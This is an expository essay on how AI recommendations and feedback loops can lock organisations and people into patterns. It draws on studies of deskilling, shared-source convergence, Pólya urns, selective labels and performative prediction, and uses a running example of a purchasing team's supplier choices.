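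Suppose the buyers at both offices chose the best supplier on 50 per cent of orders before the first office introduced the ranking. After a year with it, the first office's buyers choose the best supplier on 55 per cent of orders unaided, while buyers at the office without the ranking have reached 60 per cent through ordinary experience. The first office's buyers are 5 points behind where they would probably have been, so their improvement does not show that the ranking taught them anything. If a change in the market had instead made good choices harder, and the rate had fallen to 40 per cent at the second office but only to 45 per cent at the first, the comparison would suggest that the ranking had helped.

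The same problem affects the colonoscopy studies. The less experienced Norwegian doctors were on average 17 months further into the trial in the last phase than in the first, and might be expected to improve over that time, so an unchanged detection rate could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time, but a group of similar doctors who never had the AI would have been a better check.

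The comparison group can also have worked with AI. If the company is choosing between showing the ranking at once and showing it only after buyers have drawn up their own shortlist, it should compare buyers who have worked in those two ways.

### When assistance leaves people better at the task

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment by Lira and colleagues (2025) in which people wrote better without help after practising with AI. Vicente and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human players of the board game Go made more accurate and more inventive decisions after the program AlphaGo appeared. That study compared historical records, so the improvement may have had other causes. Go players can also study a strong program's moves at length and find out whether they work in play, whereas the medical students saw only a label and never learned whether it was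 right.

Cabitza and Vicente (2026) tested feedback more directly. They gave medical students AI advice on simulated diagnoses, and after each case told students in one group whether they and the AI had been right. Some cases depended on a diagnostic sign that nobody had explained. When the students later worked unaided, those who had received feedback got 56 per cent of these cases right, compared with 48 per cent for those who had received only advice and 46 per cent for those who had received advice with the AI's confidence level.

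The feedback group may have scored higher on these cases without learning the hidden sign. The correct answer to all of them was "positive", so students who had only become more inclined to answer "positive" would also have scored higher. The feedback group did worse on cases that followed the rules they already knew, with 74 per cent correct, compared with 78 and 80 per cent in the other groups. Over all the cases, the three groups scored almost the same, at 65 to 66 per cent. Cabitza and Vicente also assigned students to groups by month of birth, which is probably but not certainly close to random.

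People may therefore need feedback on each case to learn from a system, but this has not been proven. The purchasing team gets feedback on late deliveries but seldom on missed savings, so a mistaken belief that A is cheap could persist after the ranking is removed.

### How long the effects last

Corbett and Tangen (2026) followed people for two months, whereas the tissue-sample experiments measured errors within minutes of the AI's removal. The 375 participants held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some talked with an AI system that challenged their misconception, some talked with one about a neutral topic, and others read a textbook passage. Immediately afterwards, those whose misconception had been challenged by the AI rated their belief in it 37 points lower on a 100-point scale than those who had the neutral conversation. After two months the gap was 21 points.

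Most of what the AI had changed in people's beliefs was still there after two months. The measured effect of the corrective conversation shrank by 16 points, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found in their reanalysis that belief had risen by only 6 points among people who had that conversation. The other 10 points came from the neutral group, whose belief had fallen without any correction. Part of that fall may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time.

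A corrected belief may last longer than a mistaken rule for sorting samples, so this result does not show how long an inherited bias would last. The colonoscopy studies also do not show how quickly doctors recover, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while AI was still in use, and Pedersen and colleagues found no loss to recover from.

The inherited-bias experiments had a medical setting, but anyone who can compare two colours could do the task. The effect is therefore more likely to extend to other work, though the experiments provide little evidence about expert doctors. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly used biased AI systems became more biased themselves in all three kinds of judgement. There is also limited evidence from real clinical work. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by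 Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

In the tissue-sample experiments, ten wrong labels were enough to leave a measurable bias. A buyer may see A wrongly ranked first far more often than that, but also has invoices, colleagues and rival sales representatives, any of which could expose the mistake.

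## How shared expectations make one pattern the norm

Colleagues can correct a buyer's mistaken belief that supplier A is cheap, but they can also give the buyer reasons to stay with A. If the warehouse and the accounts department have arranged their work around A, a buyer who knows that supplier B is cheaper may find that the savings aren't worth the trouble of ordering from B. The team may then keep buying from A even if no buyer does so from habit or believes that A is best.

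### How colleagues reinforce a pattern

Coordination, complementarity and adaptive expectations, three of the self-reinforcing mechanisms that Sydow and colleagues describe, depend on the rest of the organisation. A fourth, learning, can take place in one person alone.

Coordination works because people who follow the same rule can anticipate each other, as drivers do when everyone keeps to the right. In the purchasing team, the warehouse might keep a loading bay free on Tuesdays because A delivers then, and the accounts clerk might know A's invoices by heart. Suppose B charges €15 less per order, but an order from B takes these colleagues extra time worth €25, so A is the better choice for the company on any single order. If the whole team moved to B, the extra time might disappear after 20 orders, at a total cost of €500, while the lower price would save €3,000 over the year's 200 orders.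 The company would be €2,500 better off, but a buyer who compares A and B one order at a time would miss this saving.

Practices are complementary when they are worth more together than apart. Suppose a contract template built on A's delivery terms and training new staff on A's catalogue would each save €4 per order alone. Together they save €12, because trained staff can complete the template without help. A buyer who picks B loses the full €12. Like an exit fee, this loss makes leaving A costly, but the cost doesn't grow over time. The process reinforces itself only if A's growing share of orders makes it worthwhile to add more arrangements around A, such as a link to its stock system and then a volume discount.

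Adaptive expectations concern what people think others prefer. Someone unsure what to choose may find it reassuring to follow the likely choice of others, and may fear losing standing by choosing differently. A new buyer who watches colleagues order from A may conclude that A is good, or just that ordering from A is how to fit in. Either way, the new buyer's orders become evidence for the next one. All ten buyers could privately prefer B while each believes that the other nine prefer A.

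Sydow and colleagues support their account with case studies, such as those of newspaper companies whose shared rules for producing a printed paper left them unable to exploit online opportunities. These cases make the mechanisms plausible but don't show how much each contributed.

### When only the override needs a reason

In the ranking's first month, buyers might override half of its recommendations, and nobody would ask why one of them chose supplier B over the recommended supplier A. Once buyers accept 90 per cent of the recommendations, overrides look like exceptions, and a manager with limited time reviews them. The company adds a box to the order form where buyers explain an override, and later an auditor checks that they have filled it in. An order from A may be just as mistaken as one from B, but only the buyer who chose B has to justify the choice.

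In the earlier example, overriding a recommendation cost €60 all year. Here the cost rises as overrides become rarer and more conspicuous. Suppose again that the gain from choosing the best alternative is equally likely to be anything from −€100 to +€100, and that buyers override whenever the gain exceeds the cost. The cost is zero in the first month. In each later month, it equals a fixed sum multiplied by the share of recommendations the team accepted the month before.

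| Month | Cost if the sum is €80 | Share accepted | Cost if the sum is €120 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | 50% | €0 | 50% |
| 2 | €40 | 70% | €60 | 80% |
| 3 | €56 | 78% | €96 | 98% |
| 4 | €62 | 81% | €118 | 100% |

With the smaller sum, acceptance levels off at about 83 per cent. With the larger one, overrides disappear by the fourth month, even on orders where another supplier would be almost €100 better. The ranking has not improved since the first month. If the company removed the cost for one month, acceptance would drop to 50 per cent and then climb again in the same way. This invented example illustrates how a cost that grows with acceptance can create path dependence in the strict sense.

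In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging something similar in the rental market. Headings in the complaint, available on GovInfo, allege that the software made recommendations easy to accept and slower and harder to decline. The department also said that RealPage's pricing advisers monitored landlords' compliance. If so, a property manager who wanted to charge less than the recommended rent faced scrutiny that one who accepted it did not. RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit" (Fortune, 2024). The department has since announced a proposed settlement that includes a court-appointed monitor, but a settlement is not a finding that the allegations are true.

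### Card players who kept their first routine

A laboratory experiment by Egidi and Narduzzo (1997), in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, shows how partners can settle into a shared routine without discussing it. Pairs of players had to get the 2 of hearts onto a target space, using six cards (the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and clubs). Each player held one card, and the other four lay on the table, two of them face down. The players took turns swapping their card for one on the table. One player could swap with the card on the target only if the two cards had the same colour, and the other only if they had the same number. They could not talk, and each move cost them money.

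If the 4 of clubs starts on the target, the pair has two short routes. In one, the colour player puts down the 2 of clubs, and the number player replaces it with the 2 of hearts. In the other, the number player puts down the 4 of hearts, and the colour player replaces it with the 2 of hearts. Of the 120 starting layouts that allow both routes, each route is quicker in 54, and the two routes are equally quick in 12.

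Egidi and Narduzzo divided 60 pairs into two groups. For about 15 hands, one group received layouts that favoured the first route, while the other received layouts that favoured the second. Both groups then played the same 27 randomly dealt hands.

The early hands strongly affected the later ones. The 12 pairs trained on the first route used it in 92 per cent of the later hands on average, while the 15 pairs trained on the second route used the first in only 14 per cent. On some layouts, almost every pair in one group took the first route while most pairs in the other took the second. In an earlier version of the experiment without the one-sided training, only a few pairs stuck to a single route.

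Only 11 pairs learned to coordinate switching between the routes. In another eight, one player sometimes tried the alternative while the partner kept to the old routine. A buyer who starts ordering from B while the warehouse still plans for A is in a similar position.

The experiment does not show clearly how many extra moves the fixed routines required. Both groups needed about 165 moves for the 27 hands, but the random layouts favoured each route about equally often, so sticking to one route would have added a similar number of moves in both groups. A fairer test would compare inflexible pairs with flexible ones.

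Egidi and Narduzzo argue that flexible pairs would not always win. When a player picks up the face-up card, the partner may not know whether the player needs it or is uncovering something for the partner to use. A pair that always uses one route avoids this problem. For players who have not mastered both routes, sticking to one may prevent enough misunderstandings to make up for the extra moves. A team could likewise have good reason to keep a supplier that is second best on many individual orders.

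*Target-the-Two* (Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni, 2022), a later experiment, tested whether the routine would persist without a partner. At a folk music festival in southern Italy, 480 people played a version of the game in which one person took both roles. After 16 training hands, those who got far enough played up to 16 random ones. Among these players, 19 per cent of those trained on one route and 35 per cent of those trained on the other still used the familiar route at least three-quarters of the time.

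Habit can therefore sustain a routine even when there is nobody to coordinate with. The two experiments used different settings and definitions of sticking to a route, so we cannot tell from comparing them how much a partner adds. Attanasi and colleagues found that routine helped players who had not learned the game well, as in the argument about pairs. Among skilled players, those who varied their route needed fewer moves but more time.

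Both experiments lasted less than an hour. Buyers have months to settle into a routine, but unlike the card players, they can agree to change it in a five-minute conversation.

### When behaviour moves towards a prediction

An expectation can come true because people act on it. Sydow and colleagues give the example of managers who expect employees to shirk and so impose strict controls. The employees respond by becoming passive, which the managers take as proof that they were right.

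Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people's choices move towards an AI system's predictions. They used a game based on Newcomb's paradox, in which participants could take both boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the person would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed when people chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking B alone.

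In their fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. There was no actual forecasting, as one group always saw "only B" and the other always saw "both". Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the predictions never changed.

The rise came from the group with the prediction "both", where fewer and fewer people took only B. Ordinary learning may explain much of this. Box B was always empty for this group, so taking it alone paid nothing, while taking both boxes paid $1.

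Ordinary learning explains the other results less well. In the group with the prediction "only B", box B always held $3, so people could have earned $4 by taking both boxes, but they did not become more likely to do so. In the group with the prediction "both", 30.6 per cent still took only the empty box in the final round, twice the share in an earlier study in which a random device, not an AI, determined the contents. Naito and Shirado conclude that some people reason as if the AI already knows what they will do.

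The study used predictions in an artificial game, not workplace recommendations. Nobody advised the participants which boxes to take, and only a few dollars were at stake. Still, the study shows that a prediction can become more accurate without any improvement in the system behind it. Suppose software forecasts that the purchasing team will send 80 per cent of its orders to supplier A, and the warehouse books its loading bays accordingly. Ordering from A becomes easier, so the forecast may come true, but a forecast naming supplier B might have come true in the same way.

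### Why people who never talk can choose alike

People can converge on the same choice without copying or even meeting one another. Ten buyers in ten offices may all order from the same supplier because the same system ranks it first for each of them. Heydari points out, in a model from September 2026, that a group whose members rarely communicate may still not search independently if they all consult the same source.

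The shared source can help each person and still leave the group worse off. Suppose ten buyers each try one unfamiliar supplier a year and tell the others what they find. If they try ten different suppliers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being better than A, the chance that at least one is better is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Now suppose the system recommends the same supplier to all ten buyers, and that supplier has a 20 per cent chance of being better. Each buyer's trial is twice as likely to succeed, but the team's chance of finding a better supplier falls from 65 to 20 per cent.

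Heydari's model compares giving everyone the same information with giving people different information. Leaving out smaller effects, the net benefit of common information is:

*g* − *ν* × Δ*ρ*

Here *g* is the immediate gain from using the common information, Δ*ρ* is the resulting increase in overlap between people's later searches, and *ν* is the future value lost for each unit of overlap. If *g* is €500, Δ*ρ* is 0.2 and *ν* is €1,000, the added overlap loses €200 in future value. This is less than the gain, so the common ranking is worth having. If a fire at A's factory makes it urgent to know about other suppliers, *ν* might rise to €4,000. The loss would then be €800, which is more than the gain.

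The model gives the conditions under which common information is harmful but does not measure how often they occur. It also requires separate evidence for *ν*, because one case in which variety happened to help does not establish its value. Similar choices do not prove that anything has gone wrong, because people who search independently may all find the same best option.

Heydari cites a story-writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) as evidence that individual and collective benefits conflict. Writers who received ideas from an AI wrote stories that evaluators rated more highly, but the stories were also more alike. The experiment measured the stories people wrote with AI, so it does not show whether their work would have stayed similar after they stopped.

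### When an AI agent makes the choice

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied what happens when an AI agent makes the final choice for a person. They used data from 1,000 Facebook users who had followed pages on topics such as musicians, brands and hobbies. For each user, the researchers gave GPT-4o 50 pairs of these pages and asked it to pick one from each. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised agent was given a profile of them.

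Both agents chose pages that were more popular than random picks from each pair would have been. This effect was over two and a half times larger for the generic agent. The personalised agent preserved more of the differences between users but narrowed each user's range of topics more. All these effects were small, at most about 0.3 standard deviations.

In a second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. The generic agent's choices for them were far more mainstream than their own. The personalised agent's choices were less mainstream than people's own, but less varied than the generic agent's. Personalisation can therefore keep people different from one another while making each person's choices more repetitive.

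Whether the catalogue was ordered randomly or by ChatGPT made almost no difference to how popular or varied people's own choices were. By contrast, position had strong effects for hotels and job applicants. One likely reason for the difference is that participants were choosing at least ten items to suit their own tastes, which gave them more reason to browse.

For the purchasing team, the results suggest a system that places orders automatically might narrow choices more than one that only ranks suppliers. But choosing films is a poor model for choosing suppliers, because people can reasonably want different films, whereas one supplier may be best for most of a company's orders.

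### AI and the range of scientific topics

Science is a much larger example of individual success alongside a narrower collective focus. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in Nature in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, using a language model to identify the 310,957 whose research relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

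Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by converting each paper into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measuring how far batches of papers spread out. The typical spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for others. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. AI research was also associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

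A likely reason is that AI tools work best where there is plenty of data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had little to do with how much AI research it attracted, but the amount of available data did seem to matter. Scientists could therefore have converged on the same areas without consulting each other, because their tools worked well there.

These are associations, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from those who do not. Hao and colleagues found that the career advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The measurement also does not establish that science as a whole has narrowed, because AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total and could be more concentrated than other papers without reducing the overall range of research. Most of the evidence predates generative AI,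 and it concerns research tools, not systems that recommend topics.

AI can also draw attention to neglected subjects. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, provided structures for many proteins that had none. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins whose structures were already known. They found no sign yet of a similar shift in early drug development. The rise in basic research fits the explanation that scientists go where data make their work easier. A system that made untried suppliers as easy to assess as supplier A might likewise lead a purchasing team to spread its orders more widely.

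### One system in many companies

Organisations can also become more like each other. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons for this, all involving outside pressure. Governments and public expectations push organisations to conform, organisations copy others when they are unsure what to do, and professions spread common standards.

Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, propose that AI adds a mechanism that makes organisations more alike from within. A software company trains a system on data from many customers to find choices that work well across all of them. Each customer then uses the system for its own decisions. Practices that suit the average user gradually replace those that suited a particular organisation, even if its managers never meant to copy anyone and do not know what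 data the system was trained on.

Some email software, for example, suggests how to finish a sentence. Someone who types "I hope" may accept "this finds you well", even though they meant to write something more personal. If enough people accept the suggestion, their emails become more alike.

This is a theoretical argument, which Endacott and Leonardi illustrate with their research on AI tools for scheduling meetings. They do not measure whether organisations that use the same system become more similar. The effect should be weaker if each company can adjust the system to its own needs. Two manufacturers that license the same ranking of packaging suppliers may still buy from different firms if one sets it to favour low prices and the other punctuality. If both keep the standard settings, they are more likely to choose the same supplier, and a fire at its factory would then leave both without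 packaging.

Similarity between companies can also harm their customers. In its complaint against RealPage, the Department of Justice alleges that the company's software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents, and that this harmed competition for tenants. Under such an arrangement, rents could move together without landlords speaking to each other.

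## How past choices shape the next recommendation

Most of the effects described so far could occur even with a fixed ranking, because they take place in the buyers and the departments around them. Many systems also learn from the decisions they have influenced, so a pattern in buyers' choices can become part of the ranking.

When a buyer picks a supplier from the ranking, only that supplier adds to the record of good and bad deliveries. The system then uses the record to update the ranking the next buyer sees. If supplier A received 180 of last year's 200 orders, the company has 180 new deliveries to judge A by and 20 for the other 19 suppliers combined.

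### Learning from choices, outcomes or files

Some recommendation systems learn from buyers' choices. They rank a supplier higher when buyers pick it, whether or not its deliveries arrive on time. Others learn from outcomes and rank a supplier higher when its deliveries go well. Buyers' choices still affect these rankings, because a supplier that gets no orders has no deliveries for the system to learn from.

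A loop can also exist without retraining. A language model that hasn't changed since its release may read the company's order history, or notes saved from earlier conversations, before it answers. If it finds 180 orders to A, it may well suggest A for the next one.

A fixed model that does not use records of past choices has no data loop. For example, a formula that ranks suppliers by list price and distance from the warehouse gives the same ranking on order 200 as on order 1, unless a supplier moves or changes its prices. The team may still settle on one supplier out of habit, or because warehouse routines have been built around that supplier, but this does not affect the formula's ranking.

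### How early luck can decide the final shares

Brian Arthur's best-known model, published in 1989, has two competing technologies and two kinds of adopters, each with a natural preference for one of them. The adopters arrive in random order, and a technology becomes more valuable to everyone as more people adopt it.

The same model applies to suppliers. Half of the team's orders suit supplier A better and half suit supplier B better, by €20 in each case. Each order placed with a supplier makes every later order from it €2 cheaper, because staff get to know its forms. Once A is 11 orders ahead, its €22 advantage outweighs B's €20 even on orders that suit B, so every later order goes to A. B is just as likely to end up with all the later orders, since chance decides which kind of order comes up more often early on. On average, one supplier gets 11 orders ahead after 121 orders.

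Pólya's urn is a simpler model in which past popularity is the only influence. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share of red balls always settles at a random level, with every level between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely.

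A red ball stands for an order from supplier A and a black ball for an order from supplier B. Over 200 orders, A is equally likely to get 3, 100 or 197, and in about half of all runs one supplier gets at least 150, even though neither is better than the other. Early orders matter most because the urn holds few balls at that point. The first order raises the chosen supplier's share of the balls from 50 to 67 per cent, while the 200th changes it by less than half a percentage point.

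The outcome is more extreme when reinforcement is stronger than proportional. If the odds depend on the square of the number of balls, a lead of 2 to 1 gives odds of 4 to 1, and eventually one supplier gets every further order. In about 55 per cent of runs, the supplier that wins the first order wins all 200, compared with 1 per cent in the original urn.

A ranked list can easily produce this stronger kind of reinforcement, because a tiny lead in score can bring a supplier much more attention. If the score counts past orders, a lead of a few orders can put a supplier first, and the extra visibility then widens the lead.

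In other versions of the urn, both colours keep a lasting share. In one that Pemantle discusses, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. The shares still end up equal, but this takes far more draws than the number of orders any company will place. *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (2015) describes urns with two stable outcomes, in which early chance decides which technology comes to dominate. For example, a supplier's share of orders might settle at 10 or 90 per cent, but not at 50.

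The evidence that shopping recommendations behave like this comes from simulations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled an online shop whose recommender system regularly retrains on purchases. With most of the algorithms tested, sales became more concentrated on a few items, even though each simulated customer bought a wider range. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), by contrast, each simulated person's range shrank over time when the share of choices influenced by the recommender stayed the same. Both studies used data from real people to set up their simulations, but no real shopper responded to the retrained recommendations.

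### When the better supplier makes a bad first impression

Learning from outcomes can go wrong if the system stops testing a good supplier too soon, though it seems safer because a supplier that performs badly should stop being recommended.

In this example, supplier A delivers well 70 per cent of the time and supplier B 80 per cent. The system does not have these figures, so it starts by counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each supplier, which makes both estimates 50 per cent. It tries each supplier once, then always picks the one with the higher estimate, staying with its current choice if they are equal.

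| First deliveries | Share of runs | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 56% | 67% | 67% |
| A good, B bad | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| A bad, B good | 24% | 33% | 67% |
| Both bad | 6% | 33% | 33% |

In 14 per cent of runs, A succeeds and B fails, so the system picks A. It will return to B only if A's estimate drops below 33 per cent. That would take four later bad deliveries from A, plus two more for each later good one.

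Let *r* be the chance that this count ever rises by one. A bad delivery, with probability 0.3, raises it immediately. A good one, with probability 0.7, lowers it by two, so it then has to rise by three to end one above where it started. That gives *r* = 0.3 + 0.7*r*³, and the relevant solution is 0.324. The chance that the count ever rises by four is *r*⁴, or 1.1 per cent. The system therefore never returns to B in 98.9 per cent of these runs, which is about 13.8 per cent of all runs.

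Over the remaining 198 orders, using A instead of B would lead to about 20 more bad deliveries on average. More data does not correct the estimate for B, because all of it concerns A. The estimate for A approaches the correct 70 per cent, while the estimate for B stays at 33 per cent, less than half the true figure.

The system can also get stuck when both first deliveries go well. If it breaks the tie in A's favour, it has a one-in-seven chance of never trying B again. It gets stuck this way in a further 8 per cent of all runs.

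Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. If the system overrates a supplier, it keeps ordering and discovers the mistake, but if it underrates one, it stops ordering and gets no new evidence to correct its rating. An organisation can therefore look averse to risk or change when it has merely stopped collecting information about the alternatives.

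Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to cases where people choose an apparently inferior option less often but don't abandon it. A team that still gives B five orders a year has some chance of correcting its mistake, but it learns about B much more slowly than about A.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a system that always picks the option that looks best so far can get stuck on a worse one. This can happen when the worse option's own results are consistent with its being the best. For example, if option A succeeds 70 per cent of the time, it could still be the best, since option B might be worse. If the two success rates were known to add up to 150 per cent, B's rate would have to be 80 per cent, and the system could not stay stuck on A. Without such knowledge, there is always some chance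 of getting stuck permanently, though it can be very small.

Variety in the orders can also help. If B is the obvious choice for heavy boxes, those orders keep producing information about B without anyone planning it. The team's orders are similar, so it gets less of this benefit. Starting with many suppliers is another protection. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) found that picking the best-looking option can do well on average when there are many options, since at least one good option is likely to pass its early tests. The team might then never find its best supplier but still end up with a good one.

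Training can make AI agents more likely to abandon the best option permanently. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on tasks with repeated choices and found that they did so more often than the original model. Within a run of choices, a trained agent tended to pick the best option either almost always or hardly ever.

### Outcomes nobody observes

Statisticians use the term selective labels for data in which outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. The data used to build a risk score therefore cover only the people earlier judges released.

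Hiring data have several such gaps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, breaks the chance of a recorded success into three parts: the chance that the recruiter sees the candidate, that the recruiter then acts, and that things then go well. The same calculation shows why a supplier with few recorded successes may still be good. In the earlier example, the buyer who reads down the list sees the twelfth supplier on only 2 per cent of orders. If the buyer picks that supplier one time in ten after seeing it, and it delivers well 90 per cent of the time, it will average fewer than one recorded success per 200 orders. A system that counted every other order as a failure would give this supplier a very low rating despite its excellent delivery record. The review recommends marking such outcomes as missing.

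Lenders face the same problem because they never see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the people it had accepted. When tested on past borrowers, the model appeared to select loans with a default rate of about 1.4 per cent, but among new applicants the rate was about 21 per cent.

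The researchers also had real data from an online lender, including loans approved at random, which let them check the model on people it would normally reject. The estimates based on accepted borrowers were again too optimistic, but the typical error in the default rate was much smaller, at 3.6 percentage points. The researchers also tested nine methods for correcting the training data. Only four did better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants, and the best reduced the default rate from 23.9 to 22.1 per cent. Selective data therefore distorted a real lender's model, but the repeated retraining took place only in the simulation.

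A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms comes closer to showing the whole loop in a working system. In 2022 the platform ran a campaign of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

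The campaign backfired, as late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games also took up a 3.9 per cent larger share of the treated users' recommendations than of other users', and celebrity entertainment a 0.6 per cent larger share.

Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, so it seldom showed them celebrity videos and got little evidence of its mistake until the campaign. The random assignment shows that the campaign affected later recommendations, but the researchers only inferred what the algorithm had learned. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown, which could mean that the system matched their tastes better or that the campaign had changed those tastes. Either way, a brief change in what people saw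 affected their recommendations for weeks.

### When a prediction changes its own data

A ranking can affect outcomes as well as which ones the company observes. A prediction that changes what it predicts is called performative, as when people act on a forecast and so make it come true. Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction to machine learning in 2020. They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a stable model need not be the one that gives the best results once in use. A company could still mistake it for the right answer, because retraining does not change it.

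*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles on a single stable model:

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is how much the data shift when the model changes, *γ* is how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best fit, and *β* is how strongly a change in the data affects the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that figure is 0.5, at most about 3 per cent of the original distance remains after five rounds. The condition guarantees that retraining will settle on a stable model, but that model may still be a poor one.

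A purchasing system can settle on a prediction that poorly reflects a supplier's merit. Suppose the system predicts how many clicks each supplier's profile will get and displays suppliers with higher predictions more prominently. A supplier's clicks next month are *m* + *b* × the predicted number, where *m* is the number it would attract on merit and *b* is the strength of the feedback. If *m* is 20, *b* is 0.5 and each month's clicks become the next prediction, an initial prediction of 100 leads to 70 clicks, then 55, then 47.5, and eventually 40. An initial prediction of zero also leads to 40, so the starting prediction doesn't affect the final figure. That figure is *m*/(1 − *b*), provided that *b* is between 0 and 1.

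Suppose those figures describe supplier B. Supplier A would attract 10 clicks on merit, but its profile has a striking photograph, so it benefits more from prominence and its *b* is 0.8. A settles at 50 clicks and B at 40. A stays on top however often the company retrains the system, although B would attract twice as many clicks without the feedback.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about retraining. If *b* is 1.2, predictions grow without limit, from 100 to 140 to 188 and so on. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on high predictions stops this growth and leaves predictions proportional to merit, as long as the feedback is equally strong for every option. With a penalty of size *δ*, they settle at *m*/(1 + *δ* − *b*). Unequal feedback can still distort the order, but a penalty may help there too. In the example, a *δ* of 1 gives B about 13 and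 A about 8, which ranks B first again.

Hardt's proof assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. That assumption fails when nobody sees a supplier's profile. The proof also requires part of the outcome to be independent of the model, so it does not apply when popularity is the only thing to learn, as in Pólya's urn.

Retraining may also never settle, especially when the system turns a prediction into a yes-or-no decision. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives an example in which the model switches between 0 and 1 forever, although the best answer is one half. This could happen with a small supplier that is punctual until the system recommends it. The extra orders make it late, the system drops it, and with fewer orders it becomes punctual again. Feedback would then cause repeated switching, the opposite of lock-in.

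Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study changing data and missing outcomes together in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. They prove that retraining a model only on accepted cases can move it as far from the right answer as its design allows, even if the model does not affect people's behaviour.

One proof uses an example that can be put in terms of lending. Nine-tenths of applicants belong to one group and a tenth to another, and everyone would repay. The lender's model is so simple that rating one group higher means rating the other lower. If it starts out slightly in favour of the small group, the lender approves only those applicants. They all repay, so retraining makes the model favour them as strongly as it can. If the lender had seen everyone's outcomes, retraining would have removed the preference. The proof shows that this can happen, but it does not show that it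 is common.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 400 rounds of lending to a population based on real credit-score data. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped, because those rounds also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants. A method that allowed for the worst plausible outcomes among these applicants came much closer to the result complete data would have produced. The main tests assumed that the lender knew how quickly the chance of repayment could change with an applicant's credit score, which a real lender could not learn from accepted borrowers alone.

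### A fixed model with a growing memory

Many AI agents save records of their work and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce a similar answer, so they could repeat past mistakes as well as successes.

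| What the agent added to its memory | Health-record questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only work that passed a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

As the table shows, storing everything led to a lower success rate than storing nothing new in two of the tasks and made almost no difference in the third. The strict check compared each answer with the known correct one. A purchasing team could rarely do this, because it does not know how the suppliers it passed over would have performed.

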